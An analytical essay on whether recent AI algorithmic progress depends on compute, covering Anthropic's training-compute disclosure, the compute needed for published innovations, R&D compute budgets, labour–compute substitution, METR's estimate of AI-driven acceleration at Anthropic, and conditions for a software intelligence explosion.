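In December 2026, Anthropic released figures that count against the direct effect as the main cause of recent progress. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, who disclosed this, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute and that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

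Trend studies depend on outsiders' estimates of compute, so errors in those estimates directly affect the results. If the estimates were three times too high for new models but correct for models from two years earlier, the true gain over that period would be three times the measured one, and a measured rate of 6× a year would really be about 10×. Overestimating compute by the same factor for old and new models wouldn't change the rate. The size of the errors is uncertain. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but later cut his estimate of the hardware time involved by about half in a discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

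McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, the company combines better algorithms with smaller runs, the pattern that would make Whitfill's bias exaggerate progress. The two errors have opposite effects on the estimates, and no one can tell from public data which is larger.

The direct effect occurs only when training runs grow, and the disclosure suggests that for many Claude models they didn't grow very much. Suppose a company's runs became ten times larger over two years while the compute needed for a given capability fell by 6× a year, or 36× over the two years. If every new method depended on scale as strongly as mixture-of-experts, the larger runs would have raised the measured gain by a factor of about 1.3. Even with the transformer's much stronger dependence on scale, the factor would be about 2.1, roughly a fifth of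 the 36× gain in logarithmic terms. The rest would have to come from new algorithms, better data or compute that the training total leaves out. Ho had already noticed that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation.

The statement that most models took less than 10^26 FLOP supports only limited conclusions, partly because the exceptions may include the most important models. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. If smaller Claude models learned from them, some of the compute behind the smaller models' abilities went into a different training run. The statement also gives only an upper limit, so training compute could still have grown substantially. Runs that grew from 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP would all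 be below 10^26, and they would leave plenty of room for the direct effect.

The third reason is that the totals include reinforcement learning, as Anthropic confirmed. If reinforcement learning went from 0.1% to 10% of a 10^26 FLOP training run, its compute would have grown a hundredfold while the total stayed the same. Any improvement would look like algorithmic progress at constant compute, even if much of it came from scaling up reinforcement learning.

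The figures also don't show how much compute Anthropic used to find its improvements. A company can keep its final training runs small and use many times more compute on experiments, and McCandlish still described compute as an important foundation for AI research. He also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. The data needed to separate these influences are only starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports three measures of the company's development work, including how it allocates its compute. Outside checks are still limited because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluation group METR considered most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

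## How much compute discoveries have needed

One way to test for the research effect is to add up the compute used to make known discoveries. Barnett (2025) did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* for 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading open models whose developers described their training in detail.

### Barnett's catalogue

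Barnett listed methods that the developers used, including those inherited from earlier versions of the two models. For each method, he found the paper that introduced it and added up the training compute of every model in the paper's experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips, because some methods take few operations to test but need many chips at once. The table gives that speed as an equivalent number of H100s, the Nvidia chips common in recent training runs.

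| Innovation | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| PTD-P (splits a model across many chips) | 2021 | negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| The 2022 scaling rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^23 | unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention (saves memory) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | unknown |

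Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model. Among the others, the compute used grew 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1× a year. Barnett summarises this growth as a yearly doubling. Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more.

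Training compute grew about fourfold a year over a similar period, so developing a typical published innovation now takes a smaller fraction of the compute used in the largest training runs.

Barnett found that a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

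The average hides a large change over time. If we take GPT-2's training compute as 2 × 10^21 FLOP and sort Barnett's list by date, the result is:

| Date of innovation | Number in the catalogue | Number under GPT-2's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Some of this change may reflect how much compute researchers had rather than how much they needed. Barnett found that teams with faster hardware used more compute, and one of the 2024 entries is DeepSeek's check of a training method that another team had introduced in 2022. Still, a compute limit that would have blocked few of the older experiments would have blocked all of the recent ones as researchers ran them.

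The result for eight H100s is less certain because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of the 13 without figures, 11 used more than 5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the calculation largely omits the experiments that used the most compute. However, a limit on hardware mainly slows research. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^23 FLOP in about a year, enough to repeat most of the experiments in the catalogue.

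The cap on operations rules out experiments that train large models, while the cap on hardware rules out methods for coordinating many chips. Only about 14 of the 36 innovations would have fitted under both caps.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett gives every innovation the same weight, although a few account for most of the gains. Weighting them by value could make discovery appear to need less compute. The transformer contributed most of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, yet its inventors' experiments took a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute. The inventors used a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. This is evidence against Josephson's claim that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop.

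Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the 2022 correction, the second-largest contribution, used about 10^23 FLOP. Porian and colleagues later recovered the rule with less than a hundredth of that, though they knew which answer to look for. Researchers may therefore use far more compute than a discovery needs.

Failed experiments are a more serious omission. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas with 10^20 FLOP each, retests the best 20 with 10^21 FLOP each, and then tests the best four with 10^22 FLOP each. The search takes 7 × 10^22 FLOP in total. If one idea succeeds and the team publishes only that idea's tests, the paper will account for 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a sixth of the total. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out the real ratio.

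The catalogue also omits the later work in which researchers often confirm an innovation at scale. Even Barnett's figure for the 2022 rule can't include the training of Chinchilla, which would raise the total almost sevenfold.

Other innovations depend on earlier training runs. For example, Ainslie and colleagues developed grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, by converting existing models. Barnett counts the compute for each paper's experiments but not for the research the paper builds on. He also leaves out reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

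Most of these omissions make it look as if discoveries used less compute than they did. However, researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different kinds of improvement. His figures are therefore a minimum for the compute researchers used, but such discoveries could require less.

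### Why small tests mislead

Small experiments don't reliably predict the results of large ones, which limits what developers can test with little compute. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling error shows how a rule that works on small models can fail on large ones, and Alex Paino described the same problem with many ideas his team tried at OpenAI. The team that trained GPT-4.5 was surprised by how differently parts of its work scaled, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a talk by Paino and two colleagues.

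Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.8 at 10^19 FLOP, so it is worse than the old one at that scale, but the gain grows with compute as C^0.10. This is about as fast as the gain from mixture-of-experts grew in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

| Training compute | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.8 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.0 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.3 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 |

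A team that tested the method only at 10^19 FLOP would drop it and miss a threefold gain in a large run. If it tested at several sizes, each ten times larger than the last, it would see the trend by 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP. Such tests can therefore replace some full-scale experiments, but they still take a lot of compute. The largest test takes nine times as much as all the smaller ones combined.

Random variation makes results at the lower steps hard to interpret. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for the modern transformer, gains of 0.8 and 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP differ in loss by only about 0.03, which is less than the variation between Kaplan and colleagues' repeated runs. A single pair of runs could easily rank the two methods in the wrong order, so the team would need to repeat the test many times or run a larger one.

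Some ideas have no useful effect in small models, so there is no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's essay gives two examples: training models to reason and training them to follow human preferences. Researchers could have thought of both when GPT-2 was new, but trying them on a model like that would probably have been a waste of time.

Before a large run, developers test the whole combination of changes. OpenAI began preparing about a year before it started training GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the talk, quotes one of the speakers describing "a number of very large de-risking runs" during that preparation. These runs also test the engineering. GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster of chips could supply, so the team had to train it across several, and larger systems fail more often and in more ways.

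Anthropic's Science of Scaling team studies how to turn compute into better models. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, stresses "knowing what an experiment tells you and what it doesn't tell you", according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. He finds controlled experiments hard to run because so many things change at once. His team passes its most useful results to the people who plan the largest training runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

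The compute needed for experiments may also limit the size of a company's final training run. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 partly because developing reinforcement learning methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or experiment compute.

Davidson disputes the idea that discovery needs frontier-scale compute, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs match the largest in size. Josephson accepts part of this but replies that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in a week, 12 times GPT-2's training compute. The two views are fairly close. Developers don't need to run every test at full scale, but the tests they learn most from now use far more compute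 than most academics can afford.

More compute won't resolve every uncertainty. In the GPT-4.5 talk, an OpenAI researcher said that compute was the main constraint through GPT-4, but data had since become the tighter limit for some parts of the work. Research into learning more from the same text may still require large experiments, because text becomes scarce only when a developer has a lot of compute.

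### How developers divide their compute

Company spending is the best evidence of how much compute goes into research that never appears in a paper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, roughly 10% of the research and development total.

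The $5 billion combines $3 billion that journalists reported as training costs with an estimated $2 billion for research. OpenAI's documents listed $1 billion for research after spreading the cost over several years, which Epoch AI assumed to be two years. If it was three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be about 8%. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections.

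Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million. An error in this estimate would noticeably change the final runs' share of the total, but that share would stay below a fifth even if GPT-4.5 cost twice as much as estimated.

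Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the pattern at OpenAI also holds at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
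| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy methods that others have shown to work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Three companies are too few to tell whether the idea is right.

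The other 80–90% pays for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. These are also shares of money, and experiments usually waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other work achieved half the chip utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP instead of 10%. Most of the FLOP would still have gone to something other than training released models.

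Anthropic's accounts show a similar emphasis on research but are less detailed. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most spent on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. These categories don't separate experiments from final training runs.

The figures that Anthropic published in September 2026 don't either. They cover 13 to 20 July and divide research compute between safety research and everything else. About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety. In the part of that research that AI carries out itself, the share was about 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers these shares conservative. Anthropic didn't count work that improves both safety and capabilities, or the compute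 that runs its safety classifiers.

Anthropic tracks compute allocation partly because compute is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. A breakdown into experiments, final runs and synthetic data would be much more useful for measuring the effect on research.

Total compute budgets are growing faster than the compute used for a typical published discovery. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's compute spending has risen about 4× a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the share for experiments stays constant and computing power per dollar keeps improving by 1.3× a year, Anthropic's experiment compute would grow about 5× a year. Barnett's figure for compute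 per innovation grew 2.5× a year, so the company could run about twice as many experiments of the typical size each year as it did the year before.

These budgets show that companies value experiments, but not how much progress would slow without them. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. But a company that lost half of its experiment compute would presumably cut its least promising tests first, so it might lose much less than half of its discoveries. The loss would also be smaller if better researchers, human or AI, could make up for some of the missing compute.

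### Efficiency under restricted chips at DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of large efficiency gains made with limited hardware. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best chips, so it used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections between chips. Josephson reports that the final training run took 2.788 million H800-hours, compared with about 30.84 million H100-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At $2 per H800-hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $5.6 million.

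Josephson attributes the result to three algorithmic improvements: multi-head latent attention, mixture-of-experts and less precise arithmetic where possible. On this reading, a shortage of chips pushed DeepSeek towards methods that need less compute. The elevenfold difference in chip time is hard to explain by hardware, since the H800 matches the H100's peak speed and is worse in other respects. But the two companies also used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

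Yet DeepSeek's discoveries took a lot of compute by the standard of Barnett's caps. The company developed five of the 17 innovations that he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and all five took more compute than GPT-2's training. Four took roughly 10^23 FLOP each, about 50 times as much as training GPT-2. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction also followed work by Meta researchers, whose experiments used the most compute of any in the catalogue.

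These amounts were still small for DeepSeek. At a third of the chips' peak speed, the final run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The published experiments behind all five innovations used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total, a sixth as much. A cluster of 2,000 H800s could have completed the most compute-intensive set of DeepSeek's own experiments in about three days. The total for the five innovations leaves out failed ideas, so the discoveries could have taken several times as much compute.

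Barnett and Josephson disagree about export controls. Barnett thinks rival states probably already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research, and DeepSeek's published experiments support him. Josephson expects the controls to slow the discovery of major advances, because the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale. Both could be right if the controls left DeepSeek with enough chips to find these innovations but too few to test many others. To measure that loss, we would need to know which experiments DeepSeek wanted to run and couldn't.

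## Whether researchers or AI labour can replace experiment compute

A company short of chips can try to make up for them with labour. Better researchers, or AI systems that help them, may choose more promising experiments and learn more from each result. If this works well, a slowdown in chip purchases would do little harm to algorithmic progress, but if not, the research effect is strong and progress slows when experiment compute stops growing.

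### Research as production

Economists model research as production with two inputs. Labour, human or AI, supplies ideas and code, and experiment compute tests them. Together they produce research effort, which drives algorithmic progress. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company uses σ% more compute per worker. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars.

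Suppose labour L and experiment compute E are equally important and both start at 1. Research effort F is then

F = (½·L^r + ½·E^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes F = √(L·E), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The table shows how research effort changes if AI multiplies labour while experiment compute stays at 1.

| Case | 2× labour | 10× labour | 100× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
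| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Difficult substitution (σ = 0.5) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Easy substitution (σ = 2) | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 |

With σ = 0.5, research effort cannot exceed 2, however much labour the company has. Research effort has a ceiling if and only if σ is below 1. But doubling labour gives nearly the same result in the last three rows, and the results diverge only when labour becomes far more plentiful than compute. This makes σ hard to estimate from ordinary changes in staffing.

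### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could measure how strongly the companies responded:

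ln(compute per employee) = σ · ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

With a separate constant for each company, this gave σ = 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in the relative wage went with 2.6% more compute per employee. This suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

However, a researcher in 2024 may have needed far more FLOP than one in 2016 to learn something useful, because the models were much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. The number of such experiments is experiment compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and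 compute must be used in fixed proportions.

The answers differ because FLOP became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. If the input that matters for research is FLOP, the companies bought much more of it as its price fell, as they would if it could easily replace labour. If the input is frontier-sized experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their money on them even though their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them.

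The truth probably lies between the two. Barnett's catalogue suggests that useful experiments grew over the years, but more slowly than the largest models.

Neither estimate uses real data on experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure, from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The estimate of σ would change if the true ratio varied over time, but not if it differed from theirs by a constant factor. Their assumption also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, as they acknowledge. Training compute appears on both sides of the regression that gives −0.10, so that estimate depends on how headcount varied with relative prices at a given level of training compute and contains no independent information about experiments.

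The contrast holds in most of their checks. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the two estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, which is just below the dividing line at 1 and consistent with Cobb-Douglas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

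### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The spending data end in 2024, before AI systems did much research. More recent evidence comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. Its staff examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

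Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3× or 3×. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

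That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from other developers gives 1.4×. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

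METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which fits Anthropic's later disclosure about the size of its training runs. The direct effect of larger training runs is therefore an unlikely explanation. Larger runs may still have contributed to progress, but to speed it up they would have had to grow faster or make much more difference than before.

The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed that this figure was subjective. They thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities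 research.

The pace of research must have more than doubled. Ho and colleagues estimate that, across the whole industry, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with algorithms contributing 0.30 and compute 0.25. If the total doubles to 1.10 and compute still contributes 0.25, algorithms must contribute 0.85, or 2.8 times as much as before. Cotra (2026) arrives at a similar figure of 2.5 to 3 times in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

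Labour productivity must have risen even more if researchers got no extra compute for experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas example, making research 2.8 times as fast requires about 8 times (2.8²) as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, but she raises it to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain in informal polls, but METR treated these as very loose evidence. Researchers may feel much faster because AI writes their code, even if they still wait just as long for results.

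### How much of the acceleration came from experiment compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli argues that this is unlikely, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that finding doesn't cover experiment compute.

Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which

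rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 · E^0.45

Greenblatt measures labour by how much faster people would have to work to match the benefit of AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* equates a fourfold gain with every employee doing four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking. In the model, such a gain would multiply the rate of progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1, if experiment compute stayed the same.

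If AI makes labour K times as productive, an extra unit of compute becomes K^0.55 times as valuable, because the progress it adds is proportional to (L/E)^0.55. If the price of compute and the value of progress don't change, the company should keep adding compute until E has also grown K-fold. Progress is then K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this increase and compute for 45%.

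Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI. AI's effect on labour then explains 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration, and additional experiment compute explains 36%. The other 20% has other causes. For research that is 2.8 times as fast, the factors are:

| Source | Share of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on labour | 44% | 1.57 |
| Extra experiment compute | 36% | 1.45 |
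| Other causes | 20% | 1.23 |
| Combined | 100% | 2.8 |

In this example, labour and experiment compute are each 2.3 times what they would otherwise have been. Without the extra compute, labour would have to be 4.5 times as productive to get the same result. A reliable measure of researchers' productivity would therefore help to test Tadepalli's account. Kwa (2026) estimates from the amount of code Anthropic merges that coding agents have made its researchers more than twice as productive, which is compatible with either figure.

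Some interviews fit Tadepalli's account. One researcher told METR that AI had led people to try far more ideas, because each one used to take a day or two to implement. Another was limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

The assumption of a constant price for additional compute is doubtful. A company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from paying customers, and either option becomes more costly as it takes more. If the cost of the next unit rises as E^m, the best response is to increase compute by a factor of K^(0.55/(0.55 + m)). The results for a fourfold gain in labour productivity are:

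| Rise in the cost of the next unit when compute doubles | Growth in compute | AI's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5× | 2.0× | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5× | 1.5× | 81% | 64% |
| 4× | 1.3× | 85% | 68% |

Barlark reports that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That 80% is a share of the joint effect of AI and compute, and by this calculation it amounts to only 64% of the whole acceleration. AI's effect on labour alone could explain METR's full 80% only if extra compute contributed nothing.

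Slow reallocation has the same effect as a rising cost. For AI to be credited with 80% of the joint effect, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the fourfold productivity example, it would have raised experiment compute 1.5-fold instead of fourfold. Tadepalli finds this implausible because he thinks companies constantly review how they allocate compute. He is probably right about chips they already have, although new data centres take longer.

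A fixed budget would be a more serious problem for his argument. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a company with a fixed research budget spends the same share of it on compute however productive its staff become. So experiment compute wouldn't rise, and AI's effect on labour would account for the full 80%.

Anthropic's compute was already growing fast before the acceleration, so only growth above that trend can explain the faster progress. Its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 2.2 times the quarterly average for the first half. The earlier trend would have put it at about 1.7 times. This gives Tadepalli some support, but the totals include the cost of serving customers, and a single quarter may be unusual.

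The exponents could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. A labour exponent of one third would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to 27% and raise compute's to 53%.

AI labour also runs on compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that compute as spending on labour would raise labour's exponent, but no company has published enough data to determine the split between labour and experiments.

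METR may have credited AI with the effects of any compute that AI made worth buying. In that case, its 80% and Tadepalli's 44% measure different things. Without AI, Anthropic would have lost both AI's contribution and that of the extra compute. With AI but no extra experiment compute, research in the example would still be 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 2.8 times with it. The 1.9 figure is more useful for predicting the effect of a limit on experiment compute.

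METR didn't expect experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months. Tadepalli accepts this because Anthropic can keep buying more compute. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's supporting analysis isn't public. A forecast for a company whose compute is growing rapidly is also weak evidence about a company whose compute has stopped growing.

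### A software intelligence explosion at constant compute

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, and several years of progress happen in one year without additional hardware. Whitfill and Wu worked out under what conditions this could happen if AI could do all the work of human researchers. Better algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while its experiment compute stayed fixed.

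They assume that algorithms of quality A improve at a rate proportional to A^φ · F^λ. If φ = 1, constant research effort improves algorithms by a constant percentage each year. A lower φ means that each further percentage gain takes more effort. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour in the Cobb-Douglas case, the conditions are:

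| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | φ + 0.55λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

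Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year, which implies a rough value of φ + λ = 1 for the other two conditions. At that value, AI would be exactly on the threshold if substitution is easy and below it under Cobb-Douglas.

These conditions include only the number of AI researchers, but better algorithms also make each one more capable. Allowing for this, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration sustains itself if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

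The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of past progress. It changes as follows if research inputs still grew threefold a year:

| Past algorithmic progress | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× a year (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 42% |
| 3× a year (value used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 10× a year (Ho's guess for all training) | 7% |

The estimated 9% would already be enough at 10× a year, but far too little at 1.5×. Scale-dependent gains therefore make an explosion at constant compute less likely, because part of the historical 3× depended on growing training runs. But a company that stopped increasing its training compute wouldn't necessarily fall to the rate for small models, because it could still look for improvements that work at its current scale. Davidson's point about frequent comparisons suggests that most of the recent gains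 inside companies would remain.

The acceleration at Anthropic makes a software intelligence explosion more likely than it seemed a year ago, since it shows that AI can speed up research considerably without faster growth in training compute. Cotra argues that the gains could compound quickly as better models speed up researchers further. But Anthropic's experiment compute was probably growing throughout, so the company hasn't tested what happens when it stays constant. If Tadepalli is right about where the acceleration came from, holding experiment compute fixed would remove much of it.

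The history of discovery also gives some reason to expect progress to continue at constant compute. The transformer, for example, took very little compute to discover. AI systems that predict the results of large runs from small tests would also let a company learn more from the same chips. But in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment model, a one-off improvement in this kind of extrapolation allows more useful experiments without removing the ceiling on research effort. Extrapolation would have to keep improving to prevent a bottleneck.

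Some recent models don't address this objection. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out limits on experiment compute. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham write that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Even without an explosion, AI could speed up research for a while. In Greenblatt's model, a tenfold gain in labour productivity at constant experiment compute initially makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Progress then slows as the easier ideas run out, unless labour productivity keeps rising fast enough to compensate.

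Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure the results. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling labour barely separates the cases in the first table, giving 1.3 when σ = 0.5 and 1.5 when σ = 2. A tenfold increase gives 1.8 and 4.3. Companies can't easily hire ten times as many researchers, but they could give a team ten times as much AI labour while keeping its experiment compute fixed.

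## How competition for compute feeds into measured progress

A compute race raises measured algorithmic progress only if competition makes companies buy more compute than they otherwise would, and the extra compute improves algorithms or at least makes them look better. The first condition is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what companies would have spent without rivals.

### Spending before and after ChatGPT

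Most accounts date the race from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. John Dinsdale, an analyst who tracks the cloud industry, told CIO Dive that both capital spending and new data-centre capacity had "ballooned" since then. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres:

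| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% |

The 2026 total must be partly an estimate, but Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projects a similar total, $770 billion, by extending the recent trend. Spending grew about 28% a year from 2020 to 2022. At that rate, it would have reached roughly $430 billion in 2026, a little over half the estimated total.

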